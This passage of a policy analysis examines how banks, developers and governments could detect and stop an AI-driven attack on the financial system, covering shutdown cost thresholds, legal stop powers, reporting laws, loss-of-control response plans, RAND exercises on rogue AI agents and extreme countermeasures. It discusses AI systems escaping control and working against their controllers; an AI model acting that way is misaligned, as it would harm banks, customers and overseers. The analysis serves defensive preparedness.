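Central bank lending is the strongest reason to expect that a contained attack won't cause a financial crisis, but the loans have to reach the right bank in time. Silicon Valley Bank could not get enough collateral to the Federal Reserve quickly enough to borrow what it needed. An attack could also damage the payment system used to deliver the loans. The circuit breakers that pause share trading would not help, because they do not cover deposits or payments between banks.

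Danielsson and Uthemann suggest central bank loans that start automatically when prices fall by a set amount. If AI systems could predict this lending, they would have less reason to sell in anticipation of a deeper fall. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, warns that firms could exploit a badly designed scheme, for example by taking bigger risks because they expect a rescue.

Payment systems have backups as well. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, cites failures of the Bank of England's main payment system in 2023 and the eurozone's in February 2025. These failures show that technical problems can spill into important markets, but they did not cause a financial crisis. Neither was an attack, though. A backup works well when a machine breaks,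 but if an agent has quietly altered payment records, the backup may contain the same false records.

The historical record also favours containment. *Could a Cyber Attack Cause a Systemic Impact in the Financial Sector?* found no case of a cyber attack that had damaged the wider economy through the financial system. It still considered the danger credible because the financial system has many features that could help an attack spread. Serious crises are decades apart, so one would also expect to find no case if the danger were real but rare.

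### What officials concluded in 2026

IMF staff worry less about new kinds of attack than about AI letting attackers hit many institutions at once through the same flaw. They also warn that coordinated disinformation could make investors act as a herd when markets are already under stress. Adrian and colleagues note that in 2024 the Financial Stability Board named AI's main dangers to the financial system as dependence on outside suppliers, similar behaviour in markets, cyber risk and poorly governed models. In August 2026, Bailey told the G20 that the risks from the most advanced AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). A central bank can lend freely in its own currency, but it may need help from abroad if its banks owe dollars.

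The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) lists rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on a few suppliers as operational risks. The ESRB went further in July, describing the latest AI models as a source of systemic risk with no fully effective protection against it.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, most directly supports Danielsson's concern about timing. The Bank judges that the UK financial system has been resilient, but that the risk of several weaknesses causing trouble at once has grown. Government borrowing costs in several advanced economies are near their highest in two decades, hedge funds have borrowed heavily, and AI companies' complicated financing is connecting more of the system. The Bank also finds that more capable agents and open-weight models are making cyber attacks a more prominent threat. Both halves of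 the double coincidence may therefore be growing more likely, although the Bank does not estimate how likely they are to happen together.

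## Would anyone be willing and able to order the shutdown?

Staff who suspect an attack often have to decide whether to switch something off before they know that the attack is real. Losses may grow while they check, but acting on a false alarm does damage for nothing. The choice depends on C, the cost of stopping, which they incur whether or not the alarm is real; L, the further loss that stopping prevents if it is real; and p, the probability that it is real:

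expected gain from stopping = p × L − C

Stopping therefore saves money on average when p is greater than C/L. Suppose a bank suspects that a thief has taken over its payments agents. Shutting down its payment system for a day would cost $200 million, and letting a real attack continue would cause $2 billion in further losses. The threshold, C/L, is 10%. If staff think there is a 15% chance that the attack is real, stopping saves $100 million on average, but at 5% it loses $100 million.

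A bank that follows this rule will stop for many false alarms. If it stops 20 times, each time with a 15% chance that the alarm is real, about 17 stops will have been unnecessary. A manager who made the right decision every time could still look reckless, and after a few such stops might start waiting for proof.

The threshold also moves as the bank changes.

| Situation | Cost of stopping (C) | Loss prevented (L) | Threshold |
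|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $200 million | $2 billion | 10% |
| Agents do more of the bank's work | $1 billion | $2 billion | 50% |
| The bank has a spare system and has practised using it | $50 million | $2 billion | 2.5% |
| Agents do more of the work and can also reach more money | $1 billion | $10 billion | 10% |

Depending on AI raises C because the people who used to do the work may have left, and those who remain may have forgotten how. This dependence can also raise L, as in the last row, so it doesn't always make stopping harder to justify. A spare system lowers C, but only if staff can switch to it quickly, which they learn by practising.

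The rule assumes that staff must decide immediately, but they can often wait for better information. Suppose half an hour of checking would settle whether the alarm is real, and a real attack would cost D in the meantime. Stopping at once costs C. Waiting costs C + D if the attack is real and nothing if it isn't, so stopping at once is better when p, the probability that the attack is real, is greater than C/(C + D). If C is $200 million and the attack steals $5 million a minute, D is $150 million and the threshold is 57%. At $50 million a minute, the threshold falls to about 12%. Staff should therefore act on weaker evidence when the possible attack is faster. They can also reduce D by taking a cheaper step while they check, such as holding payments to new recipients.

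### What hurried protection has cost

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent customers an update meant to help its security software recognise new kinds of attack. The update was faulty and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand, one at a time. Parametrix, which insures against such failures, estimated that the 500 largest U.S. companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, including about $1.15 billion at banks.

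That outage gives an idea of C for a security measure that affects many banks at once, although nobody chose to cause it. If switching off a shared system cost banks $1.15 billion and a real attack would cost them $2 billion, officials would have to be more than half sure of the attack before a shutdown made financial sense. The shutdown's cost depends more on how long the system takes to restart than on how long it takes to stop.

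Estimating p can be just as hard. Suppose several banks' systems fail within a few days of one another. The cause could be a coordinated attack or a faulty fix that all the banks had hurried to install. Breeden notes that patching can itself cause outages. If a faulty fix was the cause, an official who suspected an attack and disconnected more systems would only add to the disruption.

### The people who decide don't bear all the costs

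Suppose that $1.5 billion of the $2 billion loss would fall on other firms, for example because the bank's missed payments would leave them short of cash. The bank would lose only $500 million, so its threshold is 40%, while the threshold for the financial system is still 10%. If the probability of a real attack is 25%, the bank would have a financial reason to carry on even though everyone else would want it to stop.

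A developer can have less incentive to order a shutdown, because withdrawing a model loses it revenue and angers customers, while most of the harm from an attack falls on the banks. It may still act for fear of lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity. Its own rules can also help. For example, OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes a pause the default when staff can't rule out a real problem.

There is therefore a case for letting a supervisor or government give the order, since it can consider losses that the company would ignore. But officials may be biased against ordering a shutdown too, because the public will see the damage it causes and may never learn about the attack it prevented.

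### Who may order what

| Who | What it can order | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A stop to its own agents | Has no power over anyone else's |
| Developer | The closure of a customer's account, or the withdrawal of a hosted model | Cannot recall copies of the weights |
| Exchange | The cancellation of a member's waiting orders, or a halt in trading | Its powers cover trading on that exchange |
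| UK financial regulators | Almost any action by a designated supplier | Only four suppliers so far |
| EU financial supervisors | A temporary stop to banks' use of a supplier's service | A last resort, after a slow procedure |
| U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission | A suspension of trading in a share, or on a whole exchange | Stops trading and leaves the agent running |

Britain has the most direct of these powers over suppliers. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its services underpin the financial system. The act's *Power of direction* section then lets the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority or the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) order that company to do, or stop doing, "anything specified in the direction". The order must be in writing but can take effect immediately.

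If an order's purpose is to reduce a threat to the stability or integrity of the UK financial system, the company and its staff cannot be made to pay damages for obeying it in good faith. This removes one reason for a cloud company to hesitate, since a customer it cut off by mistake might otherwise sue. But the protection comes only with an order, so a cautious company may wait for one. The protection also doesn't replace the company's lost revenue.

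The power applies to few companies. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists the first four, which are branches of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle that provide cloud and other technology services. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a parliamentary committee urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

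Regulators might have trouble using the power against an outsider's agent. Suppose an agent is attacking a British bank from machines rented from Amazon. The act seems broad enough to allow an order to halt those machines. But the FCA says its oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms, so Amazon might object that the attacker isn't a UK financial firm. The designations also name particular subsidiaries, which may not run those machines.

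If a supplier breaks the rules, British regulators can also punish it by barring it from serving financial firms. They must first be satisfied that the bar won't threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The more banks depend on the supplier, the harder that condition is to meet.

The EU acts through the banks that use a supplier's service. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), usually called DORA, sets technology-risk rules for the financial sector, and EU authorities have designated 19 suppliers as critical under it. The authorities can make recommendations to such a supplier, which has 60 days to respond. If serious risks remain, national supervisors can make banks suspend the service as "a measure of last resort". This process may work for a supplier that refuses to fix a known weakness, but it is far too slow for a theft in progress, when the bank would have to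 act on its own authority.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission can suspend trading in a single stock for up to ten business days. It can also close a stock exchange for up to 90 days unless the president objects. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. Congress wrote the section with telephones and telegraphs in mind, and lawyers dispute how much of the internet it covers. Proclaiming a threat of war would also be awkward before anyone knew whether the attacker was a foreign state, a criminal or an AI agent that nobody was directing.

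### What the EU's stop button covers

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act says that the people overseeing a "high-risk" AI system must be able to interrupt it and bring it to a halt in a safe state. Under *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), the organisation using the system must give that job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Having the authority could save a lot of time in an emergency, because a trained employee without it would have to find a senior manager before stopping the system.

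Many financial agents may fall outside these rules. In finance, the act's main list of high-risk uses, Annex III, covers checks on people's creditworthiness and the pricing of life and health insurance. It doesn't mention trading or payments. The rules also don't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The rules for Annex III uses now start on December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

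The act also allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A recall would not reach copies that others have already downloaded.

### A duty to report is not a power to stop

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, but these laws don't give state officials a way to shut a model down. They rely mainly on disclosure and fines, and Illinois's law also requires independent audits starting in 2028.

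California's law, in force since January 2026, generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and allows 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a payments news service. The bank that could survive a theft of $5 million a minute for only 100 minutes would fail long before any of these deadlines, though the reports may still help the next bank that is attacked.

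Many financial attacks would not be serious enough to require a report. In California, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Other harm usually counts only if it results from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The $325 million theft in the earlier example might meet none of these criteria. Covino and colleagues think the attack on Hugging Face probably fell below the thresholds of all three state laws. They add that the reports these laws do require need to include little more than a summary, and that no federal law requires companies to report on their internal models or incidents.

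Financial firms face tighter deadlines. Under DORA's technical standards, a European bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The supervisor could then warn other banks about the same agent. But a bank's report covers what happened at the bank, and the developer may hold the only record of what the agent did elsewhere. Covino and colleagues want standard procedures for reporting incidents with internal models, and agencies able to receive and check the reports.

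### Plans for a loss of control

Published response plans deal mostly with attacks much worse than a bank theft. Gruetzemacher divides responses into three classes by severity. Each class has circuit breakers for accidental incidents and escalating measures for adversarial ones, in which an AI system works against its controllers.

| Class | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, confined environments, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI built to counter the threat |
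| 1 | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks, emergency controls on computing power | Division or shutdown of networks, denial of computing power, an international response |
| 2 | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting of cross-border links | Shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power and production |

Class 0 includes anything up to the shutdown of a single data centre. It would cover every measure that a bank or developer could take alone, so most of the thefts described earlier would call for only Class 0 measures. Stopping a group of trading agents that were driving one another into a crash might require a regulator's order, which is in Class 1.

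Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures once an incident has done about as much damage as the measures would. This resembles the rule at the start of the section, but it leaves out uncertainty. If a Class 1 shutdown would cost $10 billion and officials are only 50% sure that the threat is real, the shutdown is worthwhile only if it would prevent more than $20 billion of harm from a real threat. The suggestion also relies on damage already done, when the decision should depend on the harm still to come. An incident that has already cost $10 billion and is nearly over doesn't justify a $10 billion shutdown.

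The two kinds of measure also end differently. A circuit breaker should reset quickly once the dangerous interaction stops. If the breaker fails, Gruetzemacher wants it to leave the systems disconnected. An escalating measure stays in place until investigators confirm that the threat is gone, and each harsher step needs approval from someone more senior. Requiring approval guards against rash shutdowns but gives an adaptive agent more time. Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection and verification, which officials would use to judge how likely the threat is to be real and which kind of response to use.

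*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a playbook from the safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts incidents by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does too little harm for the U.S. government to treat it as a national event. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and leads to human extinction. Stix and colleagues worry that without such distinctions, people will raise the alarm over minor events and others will learn to ignore it.

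Most of the advice from Stix and colleagues applies before an incident. An operator should consider where it deploys an AI system, what resources the system can reach and which actions it may take, then remove whatever the task doesn't require. A payments agent that can pay only approved suppliers can do less harm if it goes wrong, which lowers L. Switching it off also stops less of the bank's business than switching off an agent that does everything. Stix and colleagues also call for emergency plans that are easy to carry out, because they expect accidents to remain possible even if researchers learn to give AI systems the right goals.

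It is less clear what should activate those plans. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers agree on and practise procedures for escalating an alarm, and that governments consider requiring reports of AI incidents.

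Some governments have begun to plan for AI emergencies. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Large U.S. banks are working on ways to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep operating after a large attack, but Mills found it unclear how far the federal government has planned for a crisis that hits both banks and AI companies.

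### What happened when officials practised

RAND has also tested how people would make these decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which players acted as the U.S. president's senior security advisers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. They first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and were spreading around the world.

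The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. They saw an attack by China as an act of war, but if rogue agents were responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to prepare for a conflict with China while cooperating closely with it, so a wrong guess about the attacker could have ruled out the right response.

They did identify some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A bank's decision to block an attack at its gateway also makes sense whoever is responsible.

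Players in every exercise questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or what to unplug first, so they relied on the government's general list of critical sectors. They also wanted estimates of the economic side effects, which means they lacked a figure for C. Many of the systems belonged to private companies, some abroad, and the players weren't sure how to get those companies to act.

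The exercises can't show how often real officials would hesitate, and the scenario was far more extreme than an attack on a bank. But Smith and colleagues found that even experienced people who wanted to shut something down lacked a list of targets and a way to reach them. Both are easier to prepare in advance than to work out during an attack.

### The most extreme options

If an AI system spread across the world and threatened human survival, governments might consider measures that would be far out of proportion to a theft. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), also from RAND, examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

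One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the resulting electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Ordinary buildings would shield many computers, and nobody can know how many would fail until it is tried. The pulse could also wreck the power grid that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

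Another is to shut down the internet, which could take several forms:

- The large networks that carry most traffic could stop announcing the routes to the addresses they serve. Most of these networks are probably outside the United States, and their operators would have to act together.
- The 12 organisations that run the top level of the system for looking up website names could switch it off. Nine are American. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI system could keep using numerical addresses, which don't need a lookup.
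- Workers could disconnect the buildings where networks meet. There are more than 1,000, although disabling the 10 to 20 largest, along with key undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic.

Vermeer concludes that some traffic would probably get through whatever method was used. Even a successful shutdown would only hold the AI system in place, and people would have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate. Financial systems are among the services that would suffer, so the shutdown would do a bank the same kind of damage as the attack.

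The third option is to release specialised AI programs, either to use up the computing power that the rogue system needs or to find and delete it. These would do less collateral damage if they worked, but they are speculative and might get out of control too.

Vermeer finds that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI system that has spread worldwide, that countries need to coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, and says they would probably be better wherever officials could identify the targets. The study therefore gives little reason to doubt that a bank or hosting company can stop an agent running on a few known machines.

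Chip licensing might eventually give governments a more precise tool. But Barnett and colleagues warn that without significant work in advance, governments will find it difficult to halt dangerous AI even if they want to.

### Getting a bank running again

Officials will find it easier to order a shutdown if they know that people can live with it. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise emergency measures if society is prepared for the side effects. An adversary would also have less reason to doubt that officials would act. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Jackson warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, in which case a bank would use its preparations repeatedly.

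Besides the option of rebuilding core systems on empty machines, Breeden asks whether regulators should require key firms to have completely separate backup systems. A separate system helps most if it uses different software from a different supplier, since an attacker could use the same flaw against two identical systems. It also needs its own credentials, or an agent that has taken over the main system may be able to log in to the backup. Keeping two different systems up to date is expensive, and staff have to switch between them regularly to be sure the backup works.

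Breeden also suggests that one bank could take over another's basic functions. Ukraine's banks began preparing for something similar in 2022 with Power Banking, a shared network of branches with generators and backup connections that can serve customers during a blackout. Breeden compares such arrangements to deposit insurance, which gives customers access to their money after a bank fails. No equivalent exists for a financially healthy bank that has had to switch off its computers.

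The second bank would need a recent, trustworthy record of the first bank's customers and their balances. Many U.S. banks already store such a record every night through an industry scheme called Sheltered Harbor, in a standard format and separate from their own networks. If an agent corrupted a bank's accounts at noon, the previous night's copy would still be sound, though it would lack that morning's transactions. The second bank could use it to let customers withdraw limited amounts of cash and make essential payments while the first bank's staff worked out the correct balances.

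In the example at the start of the section, an arrangement that prevented three quarters of the damage from a shutdown would lower C from $200 million to $50 million. The bank could then justify shutting down at a 2.5% chance of a real attack instead of 10%. This assumes that the second bank is still working and has room for the extra customers. Breeden wants authorities to treat disruption that hits several firms at once as more likely, and in that case the second bank might need help too.
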